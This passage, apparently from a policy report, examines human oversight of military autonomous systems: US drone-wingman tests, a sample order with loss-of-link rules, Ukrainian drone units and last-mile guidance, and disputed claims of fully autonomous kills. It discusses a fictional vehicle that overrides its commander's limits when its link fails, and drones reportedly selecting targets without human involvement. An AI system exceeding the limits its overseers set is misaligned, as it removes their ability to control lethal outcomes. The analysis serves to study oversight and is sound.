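| Australia, June 2025 | One operator aboard an E-7A | 2 MQ-28s and 1 simulated |
| Australia, December 2025 | E-7A crew, working with an F/A-18F | 1 MQ-28 |
| First American live-fire test, July 2026 | A human operator, location not announced | 1 YFQ-44A |
| F-22 test, October 2026 | The F-22's pilot | 1 YFQ-44A |

None of these comes close to ten aircraft per pilot. The American announcements also say little about the operators' training, so we don't know whether an ordinary squadron pilot could have done as well as people who had worked with the aircraft for months.

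The live-fire tests tested the aircraft and the weapon more than supervision, because nobody had to decide whether the target might be a friendly jet with a broken transponder. In July the YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a *digital target*, which exists only as data (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The YFQ-42A has since fired one from its internal weapons bay at another digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

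Larger trials have only just begun. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters but had not yet begun real teaming trials. In December the Air Force sent two aircraft of each model to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with other forces (UA.News, *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*). During the exercise, a pilot might have to share the CCAs with other people who want to use them.

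### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, but nobody was hurt. According to Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and test flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president attributed the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot.

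This is the manufacturer's account, and it does not cover whether a person could have noticed the error before take-off. A fighter pilot miles away could hardly have corrected it in the seconds after take-off. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls, and it moves when ground crews load a missile and when the aircraft burns fuel or fires the missile. If the software has the wrong value for the centre of gravity, its corrections may be too strong or too weak. Those who test the autopilot and check the load before the flight are best placed to catch such an error.

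### Measuring whether pilots trust the software

A pilot who does not trust the software will keep checking the aircraft and gain little from it. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme set out to measure this trust in flight. Researchers in Iowa fitted a jet trainer with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical reactions. They wanted to compare the time he spent looking out of the window to check the automation with the time he spent on the wider battle.

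More is publicly known about this method than about its results. It also measures how much pilots rely on the software, not how good their judgement is. A pilot who stops looking out of the window may have learned that the software is dependable or may have developed automation bias. To tell the difference, researchers would have to make the software fail occasionally and record which pilots notice.

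The same programme let software fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The safety pilots on board never had to switch the software off during the fights, a good result under test conditions. However, they could feel what the aircraft was doing, while a pilot directing a CCA sees it as a symbol on a screen.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which American cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people. It also cites analyses of many experiments, which found that a robot's performance affects trust more than the user's character or the surroundings do. If that holds for pilots, a long record of flights in which the aircraft did what they expected will build their trust more than a persuasive course will. Neads, Galbreath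 and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, point out that users' trust limits what a service gets from its machines. They interviewed 17 Australian Army officers because soldiers' choices about using autonomous systems matter as much as the technology.

### Can mission command apply to machines?

Broad instructions to a CCA resemble mission command because they leave the method to the aircraft. CSIS expects armed forces to build mission command into the algorithms. Hepworth and colleagues in Australia go further and want "meaningful human command" to replace meaningful human control as the standard for military AI.

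Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and they have three main objections to it. It needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to the speed of the person watching. Armed forces also already assign responsibility through command, by holding superiors answerable for tasks that subordinates perform out of their sight. Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander set the machine's purpose and limits beforehand, and have testers certify that it stays within them. They credit the term to Devitt, who proposed in 2023 that commanders write instructions for an autonomous system in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

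The disagreement with supporters of control is smaller than the two names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control share: trained operators with clear information, a means of intervening in time, thorough testing, and a framework for accountability. Only intervention needs a working link during the mission, and the American rules already let a commander exercise judgement before launch. The two sides still disagree about whether a force may use a weapon when nobody can stop it.

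The main illustration is a story in which a soldier lies unconscious after an attack. Enemy missiles keep the helicopters away, so the commander entrusts him to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and she chooses one partly under trees. She tells it to put concealment before speed, to report at once if its risk of detection rises, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. She approves when she hears of it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

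The paper presents this as *disciplined initiative*, the freedom that mission command gives a subordinate to act within the superior's intent. The commander's order did not cover what the vehicle should do if it could not reach her. It is also unclear whether the 7 per cent includes the 2 to 3 per cent the vehicle had already lost. If not, the journey is 9 to 10 per cent longer, about twice her limit. Most importantly, the vehicle loosens its own limits because the link has failed. That may be right for an ambulance, whose passenger will die if it waits. If an armed aircraft followed the same rule, an enemy could jam the link to remove the limits the pilot had set.

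Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment. Bunker thought that machines could accept risk, could not take part in mutual trust, and could only partly meet four other principles: shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change those four to "yes", though they mean shared understanding and disciplined initiative only in a functional, bounded sense. But they wrote the story and made the vehicle succeed, and they say its abilities are fictional, so the story can illustrate what mission command over a machine might look like but is not evidence that a machine would manage it.

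The strongest objection is that software does not share the commander's intent. A human driver who hears "save his life and stay hidden" knows that concealment has no value once the soldier is dead. Software weighs the two goals according to numbers that somebody entered, even if those numbers are wrong. McGeehan thinks a commander's guidance can become rules and parameters, but warns that an autonomous system may not show a person's judgement in new and ambiguous situations. He compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs following their rules contributed to a fall that briefly erased a trillion dollars.

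Software cannot bear responsibility either, so even Bunker's "yes" on risk needs a qualification. The vehicle can estimate a 10 per cent chance of detection, but the commander accepts that risk and the soldier is exposed to it. Hepworth and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with people, and rightly argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's use. But that chain may include an engineer who set a weight in the software two years earlier and a commander who has never heard of it, so the person who answers for the result may not have understood the decision that caused it.

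Mark McCallum suggested a practical remedy in 2019 in The Forge, an Australian defence journal. He argues that commanders trust subordinates they have never met because armed forces select, train, qualify and regularly test them. He would treat machines the same way, qualifying them for particular tasks and testing them again when the software has learned more or the conditions have changed. Somebody would also need the authority to approve the data for training and testing. McCallum doubts that this would be enough for people whose lives or careers depend on the machine. It would at least give a commander a reason to trust the machine without assuming that it understands her.

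### A sample order

In a September 2026 test, US Navy planners sent an autonomous MQ-20, standing in for a future combat drone, a written plan of what to do and when, and watched the aircraft carry it out (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). An order to an armed CCA would also have to specify what the aircraft must not do and what it should do when nobody can reach it.

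In the invented order below, two crewed fighters and one CCA with two air-to-air missiles protect a radar aircraft near a border. The last column marks the lines that a technical specialist should check before the flight.

| Line | Order | Technical check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy fighters at least 100 km from the radar aircraft until it leaves. | No. This line is for the people who may have to change the order. |
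| Authority | Obey the leader of the two fighters. Obey the command centre only after she has confirmed a handover. | **Yes.** Does the software reject orders from anyone else? |
| Area | Stay inside the marked box, between 6,000 and 12,000 metres. Never cross the border, even to escape. | **Yes.** Does the aircraft hold the same map, and does it turn early enough? |
| Time | From 04.00 to 06.00. Leave earlier if fuel falls to the amount needed to get home plus 20 minutes. | **Yes.** Is the fuel estimate right for tonight's load and wind? |
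| Permitted without asking | Search, report, keep formation, avoid collisions and missiles, and jam the radars on the list. | **Yes.** Can this software version tell the listed radars from friendly ones? |
| Permitted after approval | Fire one missile at the one aircraft the leader has selected. Her approval ends after 20 seconds, or at once if the track is lost or its identity changes. | **Yes.** Does the approval really end, and when does the clock start? |
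| Forbidden | Do not select targets. Do not fire at an aircraft that gives a friendly or civilian reply. | **Yes.** The commander and her lawyer decide what to forbid. The specialist tests whether the software obeys. |
| Ask the leader | Ask if two sensors disagree about an identity, or if more than four unknown aircraft appear. Treat 15 seconds without an answer as a refusal. | **Yes.** How often would this have happened in the tests? |
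| Loss of link | After 10 seconds, cancel all approvals and stop jamming. Fly to the holding point, wait 10 minutes, then go home. | **Yes.** Has anyone tested this with satellite navigation jammed too? |

A specialist has to check even simple instructions, such as the area line. The radius of a level turn is the speed squared, divided by 9.81 × √(n² − 1), where n is the load on the aircraft in multiples of its weight. At 250 metres per second and a load of three times its weight, the radius is about 2.3 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the border has to start turning at least that far away, and earlier if its payload limits how hard it may turn. Its missile can also cross the border after the aircraft has turned back.

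The commander can write the purpose of an order without help, but all the other lines depend on how the software behaves. A pilot in a fight has no time to consult a specialist about a new order. According to the CSIS paper, she would choose from missions that planners have prepared. Specialists could check each mission beforehand, along with the limits within which she may change it. For example, she might be allowed to move the box by 50 kilometres but not to lengthen the 20 seconds.

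The line on loss of link will probably cause the most argument, because as written it lets an enemy send the CCA home by jamming the link. The commander could instead let the CCA go on searching without firing, or let it complete an attack on an aircraft that the leader had already selected. Completing the attack keeps the CCA useful for longer, but nobody could then stop it if the target turned out to be friendly. If jamming is so frequent that the CCA spends most of its time at the holding point, the commander will have to accept that risk or leave the CCA at base.

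## Ukraine's unmanned forces: engineers near the front and links that fail

Drone crews in eastern Ukraine routinely lose the control link. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Petraeus and Flanagan reposted by QOSHE, reports that they launch knowing the Russians will jam or spoof the signal within minutes. A combat jet that loses its link can fly to a holding point and wait, but most of these drones carry one explosive charge and never return. Ukrainian units have had to work out in combat what an operator must decide before launch, and who may change a radio or software once the enemy has learned to counter it.

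### Two kinds of drone unit

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024, while the United States is still planning a separate command. Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi has led the branch since June 2025, when he replaced a career officer. He began by forming a group of 12 units. The branch has since grown, and *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) cites unofficial sources who say that a 446th Unmanned Systems Brigade is forming, after the 445th earlier in the year.

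Ukraine does not publish a headcount for its Unmanned Systems Forces. *USF units are striking 1,500–2,000 km deep into Russian territory*, Censor.NET's summary of a BBC interview with Brovdi, gives their share of the armed forces' personnel as about 2 per cent. Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем* gives it as 2.5 per cent. If the armed forces had 900,000 people, that would be 18,000 to 22,500.

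Most drone crews probably serve in ordinary units. Oleksandr Syrskyi, while commander-in-chief, said that each line battalion has a drone company and each brigade a drone battalion (Censor.NET's *About 60% of damage on front line is caused by drones*). Territorial defence brigades are to have two drone battalions each.

A brigade's drone battalion works for the brigade commander, who needs it to watch and defend one stretch of front. The separate branch also strikes targets far behind the lines, such as oil refineries. Both kinds of unit hunt soldiers, vehicles and drone crews near the front, so they need to see one another's reports. They share these through Delta, a defence ministry system that combines reports and video into a common picture. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in March 2025 that the military increasingly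 requires makers to connect their drones to such systems.

The division of work may be changing. *Драпатый создал еще одну структуру ВСУ по беспилотникам в обход Бровди* (2026), published on 7 October in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, claimed that Ukraine's Ground Forces had set up their own drone directorate to recruit specialists, train units and develop drones for brigades and corps. Unnamed Russian security officials presented this as a sign that the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, does not control Brovdi. Russia has an interest in portraying Ukraine's command as divided, and no Ukrainian confirmation has appeared.

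Syrskyi said that the separate branch's share of the damage done to the enemy rose from 4 to 33 per cent after the summer of 2025. That is a large share for such a small part of the armed forces, but it does not prove that a separate branch works better. Some of the rise may come from units that joined the branch, and its crews depend on infantry who hold the ground in front of them.

### The people around the pilot

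A small attack drone usually has a camera that shows its pilot the view from the aircraft, so soldiers call it a *first-person-view* or FPV drone. The pilot works with a loader, who attaches the battery and the explosive, and often with a navigator, who compares the drone's video with a map and with pictures from other aircraft. Pilots control some heavy drones over a satellite link, so they can sit far away while loaders prepare the aircraft near the front, much as Reaper crews divide their work.

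Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas*, based on two weeks with units in late 2025, describes an engineer in the drone battalion of the 68th Jaeger Brigade. His call sign, Moderator, comes from his former job moderating internet content. After mobilisation he loaded drones, then commanded a crew, and moved to the battalion's workshop for drones controlled through fibre-optic cable when it opened. He solders fuses, makes detonators, checks wires and programs the system that sets off the charge. He also takes apart captured Russian drones.

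The request Moderator gets most often is a call at five or seven in the morning from a crew whose drone will not fly. By then it is usually too late to send another. A crew may have to walk 5 to 12 kilometres to its position beside a small ground robot carrying its equipment, which can take from a few hours to three days. Some failures came from dirt on an optical connector, which can cut off the video or the controls. Moderator gave each loader a special cleaning pencil, but for weeks the pilots did not understand why. He showed them dirty connectors under a microscope.

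The pilots needed this technical detail more than a general account of fibre optics, and they got it from someone who had done their job. He in turn learns of each failure within hours. Hawley's warning about Patriot, by contrast, had no effect for more than a decade.

Electronic warfare specialists find out which frequencies the enemy is jamming, choose others for the crews, and try to keep their own jammers from bringing down Ukrainian drones. A commander in the 59th Brigade told Suspilne that jamming in his sector was so heavy that his crew struggled to find a working frequency.

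Manufacturers also work closely with units, according to *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), which is based on interviews in Ukraine in 2025. The best companies run a 24-hour telephone service and sometimes advise crews during combat. They classify every problem and pass it to the people responsible for design, production or training. One foreign manufacturer puts all its employees in Ukraine, whatever their job, through the same five-week course as its military users.

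### From a failed flight to a new version

Suppose a crew loses four drones in a row, each about a kilometre short of the same village. The pilot calls the workshop, where a technician rules out weak batteries and damaged antennas. The electronic warfare specialist then finds that a new Russian jammer is jamming the drones' control frequency. By evening the technician has fitted twenty drones with radios for another frequency, a change the unit can make by itself.

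On Wednesday the jammer covers the new frequency too. The crew now needs software that changes frequency faster, and only the manufacturer can write it. Its engineers study the crew's recordings and send a new version the following week. The workshop loads it onto ten drones, test-flies one behind the lines, and gives the rest to the crew.

This example is invented, but its pace is realistic. Petraeus and Flanagan write that Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks and hardware every few weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. The comparison is a little unfair, since an army can update its software without rewriting its doctrine.

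The maker's engineers test the change before it spreads, then the technician and finally the crew. Training organisations sometimes test new products too, and one told Matlack and Gill that its instructors would take those products straight to the front. Neither CSIS nor Matlack and Gill name anyone who has to approve each update. The defence ministry formally adopts guidance modules so that it can buy them in quantity, but a module may change many times after that. In practice, the unit's commander probably approves each new version by letting crews use it.

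Letting technicians update radios on their own is reasonable, because a bad update mostly loses cheap drones. A fault in the fuse can kill the loader, and Moderator says he worries whenever a crew reports an explosion at take-off. Updates to guidance software are harder to judge from a workshop. A new version may follow a different vehicle when smoke hides the first, and updated target-recognition software may make mistakes that its operators have not learned to expect. A unit could leave radio changes to its technicians but require a second engineer's check and the commander's approval for any change to fuses, guidance or target recognition.

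Tests on a few drones can also mislead. Suppose four of ten drones reach the village with the old software and seven of ten with the new. Even if the update made no difference, and the same eleven drones would have arrived with either version, chance alone would put seven or more of them in the group with the new software about 18 per cent of the time. Testing a hundred drones with each version would give a more reliable result, but the Russians might change the jammer before the crews finished.

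### Why the link fails near the target

A drone can follow its operator's commands only if its receiver can separate them from other signals. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. When the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger. Directional antennas and changes of frequency help the operator, but hills and buildings block the operator's signal as the drone descends. The operator is therefore most likely to lose control near the target, when it would be easiest to see what the drone is about to hit.

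One remedy is to replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it and a jammer can't affect. Suspilne describes a pilot who flew such a drone into a pipe where two Russian soldiers were hiding; the pipe was too low for a radio signal to reach. Reels of 25 kilometres are common. Satellite terminals also work where the Russians suppress ordinary radio, but the crew then depends on the company that runs the satellites. The Kyiv Independent reports that in February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, persuaded Elon Musk to disable Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using.

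A crew with neither a cable nor a satellite terminal has to make more decisions before launch. Besides the route and the frequencies, somebody must choose whether the drone will crash, turn back, continue to a fixed point or look for a target when it has no orders. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest that a commander might let autonomous systems strike armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require human confirmation within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Nobody can confirm a strike without a link, so the software has to treat no reply as a refusal. If jamming of satellite navigation can put the drone's calculated position wrong by 300 metres, the protected zone has to extend 800 metres from the building.

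These choices require both military judgement and knowledge of the drone. The brigade commander knows where civilians and Ukrainian infantry are, but the technician is more likely to know that this version drifts to one side when it loses satellite navigation. They have to talk before the flight, because neither can correct the drone after launch.

### The last stretch of flight

Ukrainian makers also sell small modules that steer a drone through the end of an attack. Ukrainian soldiers call this *last-mile navigation*. The operator finds a vehicle in the video and marks it. Software then follows it from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The software typically takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). At 25 metres per second, that takes 4 to 40 seconds.

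By then the operator has identified the target, judged who might be near it and accepted the likely effect of the explosion. The drone would therefore count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The operator can still call off the attack while the link holds, and CSIS stresses that Ukrainian operators can override the automatic functions. But they need the guidance most when the link has failed, and then they can't stop the drone if a civilian car pulls up beside the target or a soldier raises his hands.

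An operator who marks a target when the drone is 200 metres away, rather than 1,000, sees the target better and cuts the time in which he may be unable to stop the attack from 40 seconds to 8. But a jammer may cut the link before the drone gets that close, and then the drone is lost. The operator should know that marking early means choosing to give up control, and his commander should specify when people near the target make that unacceptable.

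CSIS reports that guidance of this kind raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Its figures come from interviews with soldiers and companies, some of which sell these systems, and not from a controlled trial. CSIS also puts the improvement at three to four times, which fits only a starting rate of about 20 per cent. The drones are less precise than the hit rate suggests, because Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at an exact point. A drone aimed at a truck parked beside a house could therefore hit the house.

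Drones with AI guidance were rare for a long time. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones in 2024, of which only 10,000 were known to have AI guidance, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. In March 2026 Petraeus and Flanagan still put the number of drones with AI-assisted targeting in the thousands, compared with millions that people steered. *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that one company sells a module for $50 to $100, so price should not limit their use.

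The table compares the ways of controlling a drone. The last column assumes that the equipment works as intended.

| Control | What can break it | What the operator can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Radio until impact | Jamming, hills, buildings | The attack, until the link fails and the drone usually crashes |
| Fibre-optic cable | A torn cable or dirty connector | The attack, almost until impact |
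| Satellite link | A lost terminal or a decision by the provider | The attack, while the service works |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Losing sight of the marked object | The attack, but only while a link remains |
| Search and attack without a link | Errors in navigation or recognition | Nothing after launch |

### The assault near Kharkiv

In December 2024 the 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, without infantry in the first assault. Dozens of ground robots and FPV drones took part. The robots laid and cleared mines and fired machine guns, while aircraft watched, dropped bombs or flew into their targets. The attack destroyed the positions, and infantry later took the ground.

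People steered the machines in this operation, which many accounts call the first fully unmanned attack. Pilots in different places watched shared video and agreed on the order of their actions, and the machines did not communicate with one another. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, careful planning and disciplined communications prevented the loss of any machine to jamming. The operation is therefore a better example of coordinating many human operators than of autonomy. It kept soldiers away from Russian fire, but it did not let a few people do the work of many. No public account gives the number of operators.

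In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had for the first time captured a Russian position by themselves, and that its defenders had surrendered. He also said Ukraine's ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year. His announcement does not show that the robots chose their own targets. The surrender is a good reason to have a person watching, because an operator with live video can see that a soldier has put down his rifle, while guidance that follows a marked object cannot account for this.

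### The claim about ten drones

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reports a test described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies technology to the Ukrainian forces. He said at a Ukrainian embassy press event that the test, about two years earlier, had used ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator and no video. They were to attack whatever they found in an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

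The evidence that an AI alone decided to kill is weaker than Tom's Hardware suggests in treating it as the most compelling yet. Kokhanovskyy made the claim, but Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and no video, flight record or second witness has become public. Even if the drones flew, nobody watched them choose a target. The people who searched the area afterwards saw the dead, but artillery and other drones were also killing soldiers there. The account also omits what happened to the drones that hit nothing. As a drone maker, Kokhanovskyy may gain from a reputation for advanced technology, although he also had reasons to keep quiet about a test that might have broken Ukraine's rules.

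The word "first" is doubtful too, because there had been reports of autonomous attacks by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020.

Accounts of Ukraine's rules differ. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Ukraine says it does not field systems able to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. Read literally, that prohibition would forbid the guidance modules Ukraine's own forces buy. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, which would allow the modules. Officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with companies.

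The Octopus interceptor raises a similar difficulty. It attacks incoming Russian drones without human approval for each interception, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. A mistake is more likely to destroy another drone than to kill someone, and a person could hardly approve every shot during a mass attack. But Octopus still selects and engages targets, so the official statement can be true only if setting the rules in advance counts as human involvement.

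If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the people who launched the ten drones made nearly all their decisions when they chose the area and the time. They had to be sure that no civilians remained in the area and that no Ukrainian soldier would enter it. They would also have needed to know how the software recognised people, and whether it could tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or from someone surrendering. The article gives no sign that anyone tested this.

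A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 has led to similar claims. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that the drone carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it was fully autonomous. The missing antenna suggests that nobody could steer the drone or call it back. But the drone might have used its cameras only to navigate to a place a person had chosen, so the wreckage alone does not show that software selected the victims.

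### How operators learn, and how many survive

Many drone operators in Ukraine take a civilian course before they enlist, while others move from a different job. Suspilne met two ground-robot operators who had been gunners in armoured vehicles, and bomber crews that included former infantrymen. Matlack and Gill do not describe a common aptitude test, and manufacturers told them that the average recruit has few technical skills.

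A typical recruit first has 51 days of basic military training. Those chosen for drones then spend about five weeks at a training centre, where they try several types of drone and begin to specialise. The General Staff sets about 70 per cent of the curriculum and instructors choose the rest. The recruit's unit then adds its own course, which lasts three or four weeks in the Azov corps. With a course of that length, training takes about 16 weeks before the new operator goes to the front to shadow an experienced crew. An officer who runs this last stage considers it the most important.

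CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day. That may well be enough to learn how to mark a target and start the guidance, but hardly enough to learn when the software loses a target, how the enemy jams drones or how to tell whether the people near a truck are civilians. Ukrainian experts gave Matlack and Gill an estimate that 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Nobody seems to have measured this, and people who train pilots have a reason to believe it. As guidance improves, steering will probably matter less and the choice of target more, so a course shortened because pilots need less steering practice would leave too little time to teach them to choose targets.

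More than thirty civilian organisations also train soldiers, and three large ones say they have trained over 250,000 people since 2022. Since October 2024 a government resolution has set standards for certifying schools. Some organisations can exempt their instructors from mobilisation if they train enough soldiers, which keeps experienced teachers in place but rewards the organisations for the number of soldiers they train. Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian charity, found in a study of basic training that quality depends less on the written programme than on how each centre carries it out. Instructors at one centre practise with experienced operators for two or three days a month to keep up with changes at the front.

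There is no reliable figure for how many drone operators Ukraine loses. Both sides hunt drone crews, and Russia's Rubicon units specialise in it. The Cipher Brief mentions a brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week, but it names neither the brigade nor a source, and the figure may include the wounded. Censor.NET's summary of Brovdi's interview puts the separate branch's "turnover" at less than 1 per cent a year but doesn't explain whether that means deaths, all casualties or people who leave. Fedorov wants to move operators off the battlefield and let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. That would protect pilots, but loaders and technicians would still have to work near the launch site.

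### Fast changes and incomplete records

Ukraine's units adapt quickly partly because they don't wait for one another. A technician can alter a radio overnight, and a brigade can ask a company for something no ministry has thought of. But a neighbouring brigade may not know about the solution, or may use drones that it doesn't work on. Ukrainian forces have at least 200 models of unmanned systems, and a mechanic who knows one may be of little help with another.

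Russia's more centralised system is not always slower. Brovdi says Russia mostly copies Ukraine, but Russian forces used fibre-optic drones well before Ukrainian forces did. The commander in the 59th Brigade complained to Suspilne that the Russian state handles the technology, while Ukraine leaves much of it to volunteers. A central authority may take longer to find a solution but then get it to everyone faster.

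Good records would let Ukraine keep its local experiments and spread the ones that work. Syrskyi says every strike is verified, and Brovdi requires video of each hit. Brovdi counted 1.65 million missions and 350,000 verified targets in the branch's first 358 days under him, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USF units destroy over 100,000 Russian servicemen in year* (2026). These are a commander's figures for his own force, and they can't be used to calculate a hit rate because the missions include reconnaissance and other flights not meant to hit anything.

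Video of an attack may be missing even when it is required. Suspilne watched a crew attack a rocket launcher with a small winged drone. The crew lost the drone's video, and the commander reported a hit although the reconnaissance drone had been facing the wrong way. His crew then tried to confirm the hit. Guidance that works after the link is lost will make such gaps more common unless a second drone films the attack.

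According to Brovdi, Delta stores information on each mission, but a system for confirming hits doesn't necessarily record why a drone missed. To work that out, engineers would need the software version, the frequency, the place where the link failed and the last thing the operator saw. If units stored this for failed flights too, engineers could compare two software versions over thousands of missions instead of ten, and an investigator could find out which version a drone was running when it followed the wrong truck.

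## The American reforms of 2026: technical specialists and a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

Ukraine's drone battalions found many of their engineers among mobilised civilians. The US Army is trying to train its own. In 2026 it opened careers for AI officers and robotics technicians, and commissioned more executives from technology companies. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a command for autonomous warfare with powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force.

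### Officers for AI

The Army has created a career field, 49B, for AI and machine learning officers. Slayton (2026), in *Army creates new AI-focused career field for officers*, reports that it opened in January to officers who qualify for a programme that lets them apply to change specialty. The Army set no specific requirements but said that technical or academic experience with AI would help. Selected officers receive graduate-level training in which they build and deploy AI systems. The Army expected to transfer the first group by the end of September but did not say how many officers it would take.

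The new officers are supposed to make supply networks more efficient, speed up decisions in battle, and field and oversee robots. "Oversee" could mean directing the robots or checking the work of the people who do. The announcement does not give 49B officers the authority to stop a mission, so a commander can presumably ignore their warnings.

An officer with this training could carry out technical oversight in a unit and question a manufacturer about its test results. But the Army describes the job mainly as getting AI into use. An officer whose superiors judge him by how many systems he introduces has a reason to play down a test that would delay one. A unit with two such officers could have one introduce a system and the other check it.

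### Robotics technicians

Slayton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* that ten warrant officers graduated from the Army's special warfare school at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 2 October 2026 as the first 390A robotics technicians. Warrant officers rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers, and they usually spend their careers in one technical field. Hawley wanted Patriot crews to stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient, as warrant officers normally do.

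The course lasted 19 weeks. Students learned to write code, operate uncrewed systems and defend against them. They also learned to build systems that navigate with their own sensors, without satellite or radio signals. At the end, they had to design a robot, print its parts and program it under field conditions.

This is close to the work of Moderator, the engineer in Ukraine's 68th Jaeger Brigade. The emphasis on navigation suits a war with heavy jamming. Slayton's list of subjects does not include measuring a target recogniser's errors, so a 390A technician may be better at explaining why a drone drifted off course than at estimating how many of its alerts will be false.

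The graduates go to special operations units, but not to the twelve-man Special Forces teams. A captain in the field, like the one in Uruzgan, would have to reach the technician by radio. Major General Jason Slider, who commands the school, said the Army wants people in its formations who can operate the new weapons and advise leaders, so the commander still makes the decisions.

On 1 October the acting secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, ordered posts for 390A technicians and for enlisted drone specialists in "all applicable Army units". Filling the posts will take much longer than creating them. If the Army wanted two technicians in each of fifty brigades, and the school ran two courses a year with ten students in each, training them all would take five years even if nobody left. Larger classes would shorten this but would need more instructors, and the Air Force's Reaper school could not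 find more when demand for its crews grew.

### Executives in uniform

Through Detachment 201, officially the Executive Innovation Corps, the Army recruits senior technology executives for expertise they already have, commissioning them as part-time reserve officers and using them as advisers. The Army commissioned the first four in June 2025, including executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI. Three more joined on 10 June 2026, according to Sampson (2026) in *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*. They are Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pallara, chief technology officer of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory.

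Critics of the first appointments objected that some of these officers worked for companies that sell software to the Pentagon. The Army can keep an officer away from contracts with his own company, but that does not remove every conflict. If an investor advises the Army to buy more from young software companies, the advice may be sound, but companies his firm has invested in may still profit from it. The Army would need a second opinion from someone with no such interest and enough knowledge to disagree.

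The same problem affects Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in September. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich lead it, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The study is to identify gaps in the military's capabilities and propose solutions. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes one of the Air Force's two collaborative combat aircraft, and Musk founded SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellites. Both men know the subject well, and their companies could sell the Pentagon what the study recommends.

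The other services have been slower to train such specialists, or have said less about it. In 2024, the Navy created an enlisted career for sailors who operate and maintain uncrewed vehicles. Hegseth has told all the services to introduce new specialties for autonomy.

### What commanders should learn themselves

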